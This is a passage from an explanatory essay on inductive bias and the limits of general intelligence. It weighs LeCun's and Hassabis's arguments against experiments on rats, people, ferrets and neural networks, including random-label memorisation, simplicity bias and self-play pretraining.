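LeCun's later version of the argument adds an upper limit on the number of functions a brain can represent. If we allow 32 bits for each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, describing them all takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so the limit is 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) functions. That number has nearly a quadrillion digits, but it is a vanishingly small share of the total number of possible functions. LeCun concluded that people are "ridiculously specialized".

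The arithmetic is right, but the same conclusion would apply to any finite device. A device with 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits of memory could store a complete table of answers for any task with 51 yes-or-no inputs, but not for every task with 52. If every atom in the observable universe stored one bit, the limit would rise to only about 265 inputs, compared with the optic nerve's million.

A thermostat with 8 bits of memory can represent at most 256 functions. Its share of the total is 2 to the power of (8 − 2^1,000,000), and the brain's is at most 2 to the power of (3.2 × 10¹⁵ − 2^1,000,000). Both exponents are negative numbers of about 301,030 digits, and they differ only in roughly the last 16. If a tiny share proves that people are specialised, it also proves that thermostats and every computer anyone could ever build are specialised, so the word doesn't help us compare them. Yet the same limits allow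 the brain vastly more functions than the thermostat.

The count also depends mostly on signals that no eye will send. Someone who sees ten images a second, for sixteen hours a day, sees about 17 billion in 80 years. Storing an arbitrary yes or no for each of them takes 17 billion bits, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of LeCun's limit for the brain. The difficulty in an actual life is therefore judging new images from old ones, rather than storage. How well a brain does this depends on its bias, which the count doesn't include.

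LeCun makes a better argument in the same interview because it identifies a particular bias. He imagines a surgeon cutting an infant's optic nerve and inserting a device that permanently scrambles the fibres. No information would be lost, but signals from neighbouring points in a scene would arrive in distant parts of the visual cortex, where most neurons connect only to others nearby. He is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

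If he is right, human vision depends on an arrangement that suits a world in which nearby points tend to belong together. This is real specialisation, but the world does have that structure, and so do an enormous number of visual tasks, from reading to finding fruit. The specialisation also may not extend to the whole mind. Neighbouring points usually have similar brightness, so an engineer with recordings from the scrambled fibres could work out which ones belong side by side, even though the engineer's own visual cortex can't.

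LeCun thinks people feel general because they can't imagine the tasks they are unable to do. He gives the example of a gas. People can describe it with a few quantities such as pressure and temperature, but the positions and speeds of its molecules amount to far more information, which we treat as heat. Those movements may have strong patterns that we are "not wired to perceive". This possibility is a good reason to distrust the feeling of generality. But people discovered molecules without being able to perceive them, so the limits of human senses are a poor guide to what human reasoning can reach.

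### The low price of Turing completeness

Hassabis's argument has the opposite fault, which is that it is too permissive. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with a fixed list of instructions and unlimited memory. A system is *Turing complete* if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

Very simple systems meet this standard. One example is an endless row of black and white cells. At each step, every cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 256 possible rules. Matthew Cook proved that one of them, called Rule 110, is Turing complete given a suitable starting pattern. Nobody would call a row of cells intelligent for that reason. It can run any learning program, but someone has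 to encode the program in the starting pattern.

Having enough time is also a far stronger condition than it sounds. Suppose a sequence of 0s and 1s comes from some program of at most 1,000 bits, and each program has a fixed time limit for each digit. A learner could run all these programs, predict whatever the majority predict, and discard those that are wrong. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs, and every mistake eliminates at least half of those that remain, so the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes. It therefore needs little data, but to make its first prediction it must run about 10³⁰¹ programs, which no physical system could do.

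Even unlimited resources would not make Hassabis's statement literally true. If a brain is approximately a Turing machine, its predictions are computable, so by Putnam's argument from the previous section, there is a computable sequence it will never learn to predict. The same limit applies to every computable learner, not just to people.

The appeal to Turing machines still has some merit. A person with pen and paper can follow any procedure that someone else can write down, including one that nobody had thought of when the person was born. Laplace's rule, by contrast, would never represent the idea that heads and tails alternate, however long it ran, and as far as anyone knows, an octopus can't be taught long division. This flexibility lets people use methods that don't come naturally to them, but how much it widens the range of problems they can solve depends on which methods they can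 find and how long those methods take.

### Playing chess and inventing it

Both sides appeal to chess. LeCun said of human players that "we suck," because people lack the speed and memory to search the tree of possible moves. If a typical position allows about 35 moves, looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means checking 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, positions. This would take a person 58 years at one position a second, and a computer about three minutes at ten million a second.

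Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is clearly not good at chess compared with the best computers, and only seems good because other people are worse. They also point out that writing a program that plays much better than he does is not particularly difficult.

This is a sound argument against treating the best human performance as the best possible, but like the echolocation example, it is weak evidence about breadth. Carlsen's skill is low on an absolute scale but remarkable for a brain that evolved without chess. And if superhuman chess programs are easy to write, they are easy for people to write. Whether writing them counts as a human ability at chess depends, as with the octopus robot, on whether we count what people do with tools.

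Hassabis agreed that Carlsen does not play perfectly, since he has finite memory and limited time for each move. He was impressed that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747. Chess is the weakest of these examples, because people designed it for their own amusement and it would never have become popular if human minds could not handle it. The aircraft is better evidence that human biases fit more of the world than our ancestors needed, because nobody designed the behaviour of air over a wing to suit human minds.

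LeCun could reply that aircraft are also a selected example, because people build industries around the problems they can solve and rarely notice the ones they can't conceive of. But he chose his own examples, chess and scrambled nerves, because people do badly at them, so they are biased the other way. A fair estimate of how general people are would need tasks chosen without regard to how well people do them.

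## Experiments on people and animals

An experiment can reveal a learner's bias without a fair sample of tasks. The experimenter supplies data that fit several rules, then presents a new case for which the rules give different answers. The learner's answer shows which rule it favoured.

Some biases help more widely than others. A *simplicity bias* favours rules with short descriptions, whatever they are about, while a *content bias* favours rules about particular things. Suppose every bad bowl of oatmeal so far was dull and reeked, and every tasty one was bright and didn't reek. "Dull bowls are bad" and "bowls that reek are bad" fit the evidence equally well and are equally short, so a simplicity bias favours neither, and an eater who blames the smell has a content bias. That content bias helps mainly with food, whereas a simplicity bias helps with any subject that has simple patterns, such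 as tides or grammar.

The two cannot be sharply separated, because a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to express it. An experimenter can still test whether content matters by swapping the features' roles in a rule. If people learn the new rule as quickly as the old one, content made little difference to learning.

### Taste and illness in rats

*Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966) found a clear content bias in rats. When a rat licked at a water spout, it tasted a flavour and set off a light and a noise. Some rats then received an electric shock, and others were made ill with a toxin or X-rays. The flavour occurred together with the light and noise, so the rats had no evidence about which had caused the shock or illness.

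When the cues later occurred separately, the shocked rats avoided the bright, noisy water but not the flavoured water. The rats that had been ill did the opposite. The rats must have treated some pairings of cue and consequence as more likely than others. If flavours were simply more noticeable to rats than lights and noises, the shocked rats would have avoided the flavour too.

Several journals rejected the paper, as Garcia (1981) recalls, so the researchers repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made the rats avoid pellets of a particular size, and illness made them avoid pellets with a particular taste.

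Illness usually comes from something an animal has swallowed, so this bias suits the world rats live in. It would mislead them in a laboratory where flashing lights caused nausea. The experiment does not show whether rats are born with the bias, because these rats had eaten many meals before it began and could have learned it from them.

### The difficulty of logical rules

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), the psychologist Jacob Feldman tested whether people find rules harder to learn when their shortest descriptions are longer. The rules sorted drawings of amoebas by three or four yes-or-no features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. A screen showed every possible amoeba, divided into members and non-members of an invented species, for 10 to 20 seconds. The amoebas then appeared one at a time, and the participant said whether each was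 a member. The 215 participants worked in six groups of 20 to 57.

Feldman measured a rule by its *Boolean complexity*, the total number of times features appear in the shortest formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not". In the oatmeal example, there are 70 ways to make exactly four of the eight kinds tasty. Six of them depend on one feature, as in "tasty if hot", and have a complexity of 1. Six more compare two features, as in "tasty if hot and bright, or cold and dull", and have a complexity of 4. Another 56 have a complexity of 6. The last two depend on whether the number of features present is odd or even, and have a complexity of 10. Experiments from 1961 had already found that people have more trouble learning the rules with higher complexity.

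Feldman tested 41 types of rule. These cover every possible way to pick out two, three or four members using three or four features, so he could not have picked only the rules that people find easy. Accuracy fell as the rules became more complex. The computer assigned the features to their roles at random, so a preference for a particular feature, such as size, could not explain the trend.

Participants did better when the smaller group of amoebas was labelled "examples", although swapping the labels does not change the complexity. Complexity and labelling together explained about half of the variation in scores. Feldman attributes the rest to unknown strategies and processes.

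The length of a rule still depends on the language used to describe it. The hardest rule takes ten mentions of a feature, but it would take only three in a language with a symbol for "an odd number of". A creature that could see at a glance whether a number was odd or even might find the rule easy. The experiment is therefore evidence about which descriptions are short for people, as well as evidence that people prefer short ones.

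Every amoeba in the test had already appeared on the training screen, so the scores measure how well people could grasp and remember a rule, not off-training-set error. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, considered the result important but asked how far it would extend beyond such a restricted kind of concept. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, tested regular and highly irregular categories that varied along two dimensions, and description length again accounted well for people's performance.

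### Chains of learners

A bias that is hard to see in one person can build up along a chain of people. In *iterated learning*, each person learns from the previous person's answers. The article *Iterated Learning* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea to Frederic Bartlett's early work on memory, in which people reproduced what they remembered of a picture or story for the next person to memorise.

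A small calculation shows how the bias takes over. Suppose there are only two possible rules, "rising" and "falling", and every learner initially gives "rising" a probability of 80%. Each learner gets one clue from the previous learner, which points to that learner's rule nine times out of ten. It then updates its probabilities and picks a rule at random according to them. If the true rule is "falling", the first learner picks "rising" with probability 37%, the second with probability 57% and the ninth with probability just under 80%. By then the true rule has almost no effect on the answers, which reflect the learners' initial bias.

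Psychologists ran chains like this with 288 undergraduates at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. Each student saw a horizontal bar and guessed the height of a matching vertical bar. After each of 50 practice guesses, the screen showed the correct height. The student then made 50 more guesses without correction, half of them for new widths, and these guesses became the "correct" heights for the next student. There were 32 chains of nine students. Eight began with a rising straight line, eight with a falling one, eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with random pairs of widths and heights.

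By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising straight line. These included all eight chains that began with one and, more informatively, 20 of the 24 that did not. Three chains settled on a falling line, and one did not settle.

The drift from curves and random pairs to straight lines fits a simplicity bias. But a falling line is about as simple to describe as a rising one, so the preference for rising lines looks more like a content bias. Perhaps people learn it from experience, since wider things are often taller too.

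The chains do not measure how strong either bias is, because the result depends on how people choose as well as on what they expect. In the calculation above, if each learner always picked the more probable rule instead of choosing at random, the chain would end up split evenly between "rising" and "falling", even though every learner began with a probability of 80% for "rising". The bias also does not prevent people from learning other patterns. In all eight chains that began with a falling line, at least one student reproduced it.

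### A video game without familiar cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people rely on what they already know. They designed a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and takes a key to a door. They then changed how the game looked or responded, but kept its underlying structure and the shortest route to the door. They gave each version to 120 new players and told them nothing about the goal.

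| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures hide where the player can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures hide this, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
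| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues about objects are missing | 20 | 40 |

Turning the game on its side or reversing the arrow keys raised the average time to about three minutes. The version without visual cues was so hard that many players gave up, and Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25 to encourage people to finish. Many of those who finished said they had to memorise the game.

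Players lost more time when they could not tell where objects were than when they could see the objects but not recognise them. The most helpful expectations were therefore broad ones, such as that things that look alike behave alike, rather than specific ones, such as that keys open doors. The expectation about similar things is close to a simplicity bias, because one rule for all ladders is shorter than a separate rule for each.

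Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, to check that the new pictures were not simply harder to process. It played a smaller game because the full one was too hard for such programs at the time. Hiding what objects were, where they were or where to walk made no significant difference to its performance. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Its neural network applied the same processing to every part of the picture, which gave it a built-in bias towards visual similarity.

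People still needed far fewer actions than the program when they lost some of their cues. In another small game, 40 players needed about 3,000 actions with the normal pictures, and 40 others needed about 6,500 when the pictures gave no hint of what things were or did. The program needed about four million either way, about 600 times as many as the second group. But people had a lifetime of other experience to draw on, while the program started with none.

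The same expectations can also hurt performance. Thirty people played a game that showed a robot and a princess, with extra rewards hidden in the empty space. They assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The theorems describe this trade-off, but how much people lose by it depends on how often rewards are hidden in places that look empty.

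### Shortest and longest tours

To support the claim that human intelligence is specialised, Chollet (2019) compares two versions of the travelling salesman problem. People are good at finding short round trips through a set of points, but when asked for the longest round trip, they do worse than a very simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) uses the same comparison to argue that human intelligence is not general.

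The evidence for the first half is strong. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected over 20 million tours from 1,107 people on 150,000 problems with 10 to 24 points for *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search*. With 24 points there are about 10²² possible tours, yet people's tours were only about 10% longer than the shortest. In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, which covers problems with up to 120 points, the time people took rose roughly in proportion to the number of points.

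For the second half, Chollet cites a review, *Human Performance on the Traveling Salesman and Related Problems* (MacGregor and Chu, 2011), and experiments that tested only how well people find short tours. Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006) compared short and long tours directly in *Optimizing and "Pessimizing"*. In two experiments, people were significantly better at finding short tours than long ones, and on long tours they did significantly worse than the farthest-point rule. Chollet's claim matches these results.

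Chronicle and colleagues reasoned that if people used general spatial intelligence, they should be equally good at both tasks. They took the difference as consistent with a specific, inborn ability to find short routes. That inference holds only if the two tasks are equally hard for a general learner, but their solutions also differ in shape. On a flat surface, a shortest tour never needs to cross itself, so it looks like the outline of a shape. For four points at the corners of a square with 1 km sides, the shortest tour follows the sides and is 4 km long, while the longest tours cross in the middle and are about 4.83 km long. Someone good at seeing outlines would find short tours easier without any special ability to find routes.

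Fekete (2016) proves in *Finding Longest Geometric Tours* that if we measure distances along a street grid, a computer can find the longest tour in time proportional to the number of points. No known method finds the shortest tour that quickly. So when people have more trouble with long tours than with short ones, the reason probably lies in people rather than in the problem.

Practice could also explain the result, since people spend their lives trying to avoid unnecessary walking and the experiments tested adults without training. Anyone who learned the farthest-point rule could apply it with a ruler and match its results. The comparison therefore shows how people are biased when unprompted, without showing that they couldn't learn to do better.

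The bias may also be more than a crude trick for finding short tours. Yan and colleagues compared people's tours with those produced by several methods. A person's tour was more like another person's than like the tours produced by three simple rules that psychologists had proposed as models of human performance. But on average it shared 58% of its links with the shortest tour and 50% with another person's, so many of the detours must be individual mistakes rather than a common human pattern.

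### Learning to echolocate

None of these experiments measures how broad human ability is, because researchers chose all the tasks. A researcher looking for biases picks tasks that expose them, and even Feldman's complete list of rules used features that people can easily see. Nobody knows what share of the world's problems such tasks represent. LeCun's optic-nerve count avoids this selection, but only by including signals that no eye will ever send.

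Experiments can test narrower claims about the breadth of intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people adapt extremely well within the range of tasks they evolved for, but say people cannot adapt at a high level to many tasks outside that range, such as echolocation.

Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021), in *Human click-based echolocation*, trained blind and sighted people aged 21 to 79 to find their way using the echoes of clicks. The training took 20 sessions over ten weeks and included practical and virtual navigation. Both groups improved considerably on every measure, and some trainees performed about as well as experts by the end. Sighted people did better than blind people on some tasks, possibly because the sighted people were younger.

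Thaler, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance*, tested eight blind expert echolocators who had used mouth clicks every day for more than three years. The participants could detect a change of 3 cm in the distance of an object half a metre away, and of 7 cm at a metre and a half. A 3 cm change alters the echo's timing by less than a five-thousandth of a second. *The Flexible Action System* reports that blind experts walking with echolocation may control their speed and path in nearly the same way as sighted people. But echoes often miss obstacles on the ground, so it recommends using a long cane as well.

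These results show that ordinary adults can learn a useful form of echolocation in weeks, but not that anyone can match a bat, because the experiments judged success against experts. Goldfeder and colleagues could therefore keep their example by defining "a high level" as what bats achieve. They could also say that echolocation is within the evolved range after all, because human ears evolved to locate sounds. But if every skill that people learn counts as within the range, no experiment could find a skill outside it.

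Thaler and Norman (2021), in *No effect of 10-week training in click-based echolocation on auditory localization*, found that echolocation training did not make blind people better at locating sounds in general. People can thus learn a wide range of skills even if they have to learn many of them separately.

### Ferrets with rewired brains

The part of the brain that does a particular job can also change. In newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) redirected nerve fibres from the eye into the pathway that normally carries sound. Signals from the eye then reached the auditory cortex, which had lost its usual input.

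The researchers wanted to know whether the ferrets would treat these signals as light or as sound. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the test, in which the researchers rewired only one side of the brain. The ferrets learned to go left when a light appeared to the normal side and right when they heard a sound. The researchers then showed a light to the rewired side. If signals in the auditory cortex always seemed like sounds, the ferrets should have gone right, but they went left.

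The rewired pathway also let the ferrets tell coarse stripes from fine ones, although they saw less detail than through the normal pathway. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* that cells in the rewired area were grouped by the angle of the lines they responded to, as they are in the visual cortex. Sur told MIT News that the rewired area was less neatly organised than the normal visual cortex.

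This is good evidence that the auditory cortex is not permanently specialised for sound. It is weaker evidence about the range of tasks a ferret can learn, because ferrets evolved to see. The experiment changed which brain tissue processed vision, whereas the echolocation training taught people a new skill.

The result is also compatible with LeCun's prediction that a child with a scrambled optic nerve would never see well. In the ferrets, neighbouring points in the eye still sent signals to neighbouring points in the cortex, and LeCun's imaginary device would destroy that arrangement. The cortex may be able to learn from either light or sound but still depend on neighbouring inputs being related. Such a bias would be broader than the rats' suspicion of tastes, because neighbouring points in a scene and neighbouring pitches in a sound both tend to vary together.

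## Experiments on neural networks

A neural network is a learner whose guessed rule depends on many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights step by step so that the network makes fewer errors on its examples. Networks are easier to test for bias than people or ferrets, because a researcher can start with an untrained network and train many copies of it on different data. A few kinds of network now handle text, photographs and speech. That would be surprising if each kind of data needed its own bias, so researchers have looked for a bias that suits all of them.

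### Memorising random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then replaced the 50,000 training labels with random ones and trained the same networks again. Two of the networks in the table are *convolutional*, a design meant for images, and two are *fully connected*, a more general design.

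| Network | Weights (millions) | New photographs right, true labels | Training photographs right, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 | 85.8% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 | 52.4% | 100% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 | 50.5% | 99.3% |

All four networks memorised nearly all the random labels, but they classified about 10% of new photographs correctly, which is no better than chance. They had more than enough capacity to store the labels. The labels contain about 166,000 bits, and 1.65 million weights of 32 bits each can hold about 53 million.

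The capacity of these networks therefore can't explain why they generalise. The network that classified 86% of new photographs correctly could have stored the same training labels and guessed at random on new photographs. Large networks can provably approximate any function, but so can histograms, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out. Removing two standard safeguards against memorising, penalising large weights and training on randomly cropped photographs, lowered Inception's accuracy only from 89% to 86%.

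One explanation had been that training in effect confines a large network to a small set of simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a network confined this way would have failed to fit the random labels. Training could still have a weaker bias toward simplicity, in which the network can represent almost any rule but learns a complicated one only when no simple rule fits.

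*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that memorising random labels for photographs can help a network learn the true labels of other photographs afterwards, although under some conditions it hinders this.

Suzuki and Wang instead attribute the random-label result to the data. They prove a limit on how far a learner's error on new examples can exceed its training error. The limit depends on how evenly the data source spreads its probability over the possible examples, not on the size of the network. Random labels make that spread more even, so overfitting can be worse. But the limit is useful only when the number of training examples is comparable to the number of different examples that are likely to occur. Photographs almost never repeat, so 50,000 of them are far too few. With so little data, every learner would fail on some target function, and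 the networks succeed because the true labels don't follow a function on which they would fail.

### Shuffled pixels

The convolutional Inception network beat the better of the two fully connected networks by 33 percentage points, although they are about the same size and both can memorise anything in the training set. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image and applies the same weights to every patch, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner detects edges everywhere. The network then has much less to learn if neighbouring pixels are related and objects can appear anywhere in the picture.

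Suppose we choose one random rearrangement of the pixels and apply it to every photograph, in both training and testing. No information is lost, since anyone who knows the rearrangement can undo it. LeCun imagined doing this to an infant's optic nerve.

Shuffling the pixels makes no difference to a fully connected network. Each unit in its first layer has a separate weight for every pixel, and the weights start at random, so the network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. On average it should still classify about 52% of new photographs correctly. Each patch the convolutional network processes now contains pixels from all over the scene. Zhang and colleagues found that such a network can still fit the shuffled training photographs perfectly. But its filters no longer detect patterns that recur from place to place, so the bias that gave it its lead no longer helps.

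Each photograph has 1,024 pixels, and the number of ways to arrange them has 2,640 digits. For any arrangement, an engineer could build a network that first undoes the shuffle and then applies the usual filters. It would do as well on those shuffled photographs as Inception does on ordinary ones, but badly on ordinary ones. Nobody would have a reason to prefer the usual design if all arrangements were equally common, but cameras produce only one of them.

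### Simple data and simple rules

The convolutional bias is fairly specific. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that networks also have a much broader bias, toward low Kolmogorov complexity, and that real data tend to have low complexity too.

The experiments began with data compression. An ordinary compression program reduced a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the program needed to recover them. When the contents were shuffled first, they compressed to 837 megabytes. Wasteful storage would have affected both versions, so the difference comes from order in the text. Recorded speech also compressed better before shuffling, to 8.36 gigabytes against 9.69.

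Compressing the labels matters more for learning. A trained network gives each possible label a probability, and a standard coding method can store the correct label in about log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the network gave it. Writing down 50,000 labels from ten classes directly takes 166,000 bits. If a network always gives the correct label a probability of 80%, the labels take only 16,000 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the network. This saves space only if that description is short, so Goldblum and colleagues trained networks in a restricted way that let them describe all the weights with at most a few thousand numbers. They compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and of most of the tabular datasets they tried.

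Random labels cannot be compressed in this way. Goldblum and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a network can predict them appreciably better than chance only if its own description is comparable in length to the list of labels. The networks that memorised random labels for CIFAR-10 are consistent with this result, because their weights could store the list many times over.

The next experiment gave an image network the wrong kind of data. Goldblum and colleagues took tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each column into a pixel, and trained a small convolutional network on the resulting pictures. Neighbouring pixels in them have nothing to do with each other. The network still predicted well on new rows, and a guarantee based only on its simplicity accounted for most of its performance. In the guarantee, with probability 1 − δ,

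error on new examples ≤ training error + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*),

where *K* is the length of the compressed network in bits and *n* is the number of training examples. For a network of 2,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the error on new examples exceeds the training error by at most 8.3 percentage points, with 99% probability. This is good evidence that a bias designed for photographs doesn't ruin a network for everything else. It doesn't show that the image network matches methods designed for tables.

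### Language models before and after training

Goldblum and colleagues also tested *language models*, networks that predict the next piece of a text. They generated number sequences from short formulas such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula that generates it. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, favoured simple sequences more than much smaller versions did.

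GPT-3 had read a huge amount of text, so it could have learned this preference from its training. To check, the researchers had untrained versions of an older model, GPT-2, produce sequences made up of two symbols. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that generates it when repeated. In sequences ten symbols long, these models produced simple ones far more often than chance would. The table gives the average complexity of 100,000 sequences, each 100 symbols long.

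| Source of the sequences | Untrained | Trained on text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, base version | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2, medium version | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2, large version | 98.00 | 46.34 |

For sequences of coin tosses, the average is 98.36. The untrained models' preference is therefore real but tiny, about 0.4 on a scale of 100, and statistically clear only because the sample was so large. Nearly all of the trained models' preference came from the training text. This is better evidence that human text has simple patterns than that language models start with a strong bias towards them.

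### One learner for small and large data sets

Practitioners often choose a small network when they have few examples and a large one when they have many. People sometimes cite the no free lunch theorems as evidence that someone must always make this choice. Goldblum and colleagues instead combined the outputs of two networks and penalized reliance on the larger one. The table shows the percentage of new photographs each learner classified correctly. ImageNet has over a million photographs, many more than the other two collections.

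| Learner | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (small) | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT (large) | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Swin (large) | 74.7 | 64.2 | 83.6 |
| GoogLeNet and ViT | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |
| GoogLeNet and Swin | 93.8 | 75.4 | 83.2 |

The combination with Swin is within half a point of the better network on all three tests. The combination with ViT loses three points on CIFAR-100. Both perform far better across the tests as a whole than any single network in the table, though they require running two networks. All three tests use photographs, however.

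Goldblum and colleagues also calculate how much a lucky score can mislead when models are chosen automatically. If someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and keeps the best, its error on new examples will almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-out ones. This doesn't guarantee that any of the models is good. Automatic selection works because the candidates already include some that suit the world.

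### Weakening the preference for simplicity

If a preference for simplicity makes networks generalise, a network with a weaker preference should do worse on simple problems. Chris Mingard and colleagues tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*.

Such a preference can arise even in a single artificial unit. Suppose each bowl of oatmeal is described by three features, each written as +1 or −1. The unit multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a fourth number, and predicts "tasty" if the total is positive. If all four numbers are chosen at random between −1 and 1, the unit has a 1/48 probability of calling every bowl tasty, which happens when the fourth number is greater than the sum of the weights' absolute values. "Tasty if hot" also has probability 1/48. Under the uniform distribution, each rule would have probability 1/256. The rule that Feldman's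 complexity measure ranks as the hardest, which depends on whether the number of features present is odd, never comes up. The two simple rules are more likely because many settings of the four numbers produce the same simple rule, even though the unit wasn't explicitly designed to favor simplicity.

Mingard and colleagues studied a fully connected network of ten layers that takes seven yes-or-no features as input. A rule gives a yes-or-no answer for each of the 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible rules. They filled the network with random weights 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. They measured a rule's complexity by how far a compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers, and found that the probability of a rule fell roughly exponentially with its complexity.

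They could then weaken this preference by drawing the weights from a wider range. They trained each version on 64 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit any such training set, and picking one of them at random did no better than chance. The network with the stronger preference did much better on simple targets, but the difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex ones. Averaged over all 2¹²⁸ targets, the two networks must perform equally well.

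Both networks learned from the same kind of data and fitted it perfectly, so the difference between them can't come from the data. Earlier studies had shown only that networks that generalise well also favour simple functions. Some other property could still have been the reason they generalised well.

The weakened network was still heavily biased toward simple rules, giving the simplest ones about 10²⁵ times the average probability. This was not enough, because the number of rules roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each extra bit also halves a rule's probability, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If each extra bit instead multiplies a rule's probability by 0.6, each level is 1.2 times as likely as the one below, and the level 100 bits higher is about 83 million times as likely. The network will then nearly always learn a rule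 that is far too complicated.

The pattern was similar for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks whose initial weights were spread more widely made more errors, and the gap between the networks narrowed when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the digits' labels. These problems are too large for calculating the probability of each rule, so the match with the small example is less exact. Mingard and colleagues could not make the preference for simple rules much stronger, and they warn that too strong a preference would make complex targets hard to learn.

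A rule that is simple to program is not always simple for a neural network. The odd-or-even rule has a very short program, but its answer changes whenever any one feature changes. Widening the range of the weights makes a network's output more sensitive to small changes in the input, so the experiment can't fully separate a preference for short descriptions from a preference for smooth rules. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the design behind most language models, fail on some simple problems with recursive structure, partly because they do a limited amount of computation for each input.

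A simple rule can also be wrong. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems which have puzzled engineers for decades are unlikely to have trivial solutions, and that a simple solution to one of them probably relies on a superficial feature, such as the water in pictures of water birds. A network that learns such a rule can pass tests on data from the same source and fail on other data. The paper proposes training a deliberately small network first and treating whatever it can learn with suspicion. On data with such superficial features, the useful bias is partly against simple solutions.

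### Training on random programs

A stronger test of shared structure is to train a network on one kind of data and try it on another. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a language model trained on text can also compress images and audio. Compression requires good prediction, so the model must have found some patterns in the images and audio. But human text already contains a lot of information about the world.

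Some researchers have trained networks without natural data. To approximate Solomonoff induction, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of randomly chosen programs. The networks could then predict the output of other kinds of algorithm. In 2025 Peter Bloem found that training on the results of random computations also helps with real data, and that larger networks benefit more.

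In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two networks, both starting from random weights. The *generator* writes programs in a language with eight basic instructions and ten abbreviations for common combinations. The *learner* tries to predict each byte (a number from 0 to 255) of the programs' output. The generator's reward is highest when a program's output would change the learner's weights substantially and in much the same direction as its recent training has. The generator therefore tends to produce patterns that the learner is partway through learning. Rewarding it for difficult output would not work, because it could print random bytes.

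The researchers compared this "self-play" with training on programs made of random instructions, with shorter programs more likely. The table shows the average penalty of learners with one million weights, in bits per byte, on data that neither network had trained on. A learner that gives every possible byte the same probability has a penalty of 8.

| Data | Random programs | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
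| English text from the web | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| Program code in C | 7.92 | 4.16 |
| Formal mathematical proofs | 7.39 | 3.38 |
| Photographs | 7.83 | 5.96 |
| Speech | 3.93 | 2.27 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 |
| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Self-play helped with every kind of data except random bytes, where there was nothing to learn. The gains on speech, melodies and photographs are hard to explain unless these share some structure with the output of short programs. The learner could also learn new tasks from examples, without further training. It learned to reverse strings almost perfectly, and it began to add pairs of numbers correctly after about eight examples.

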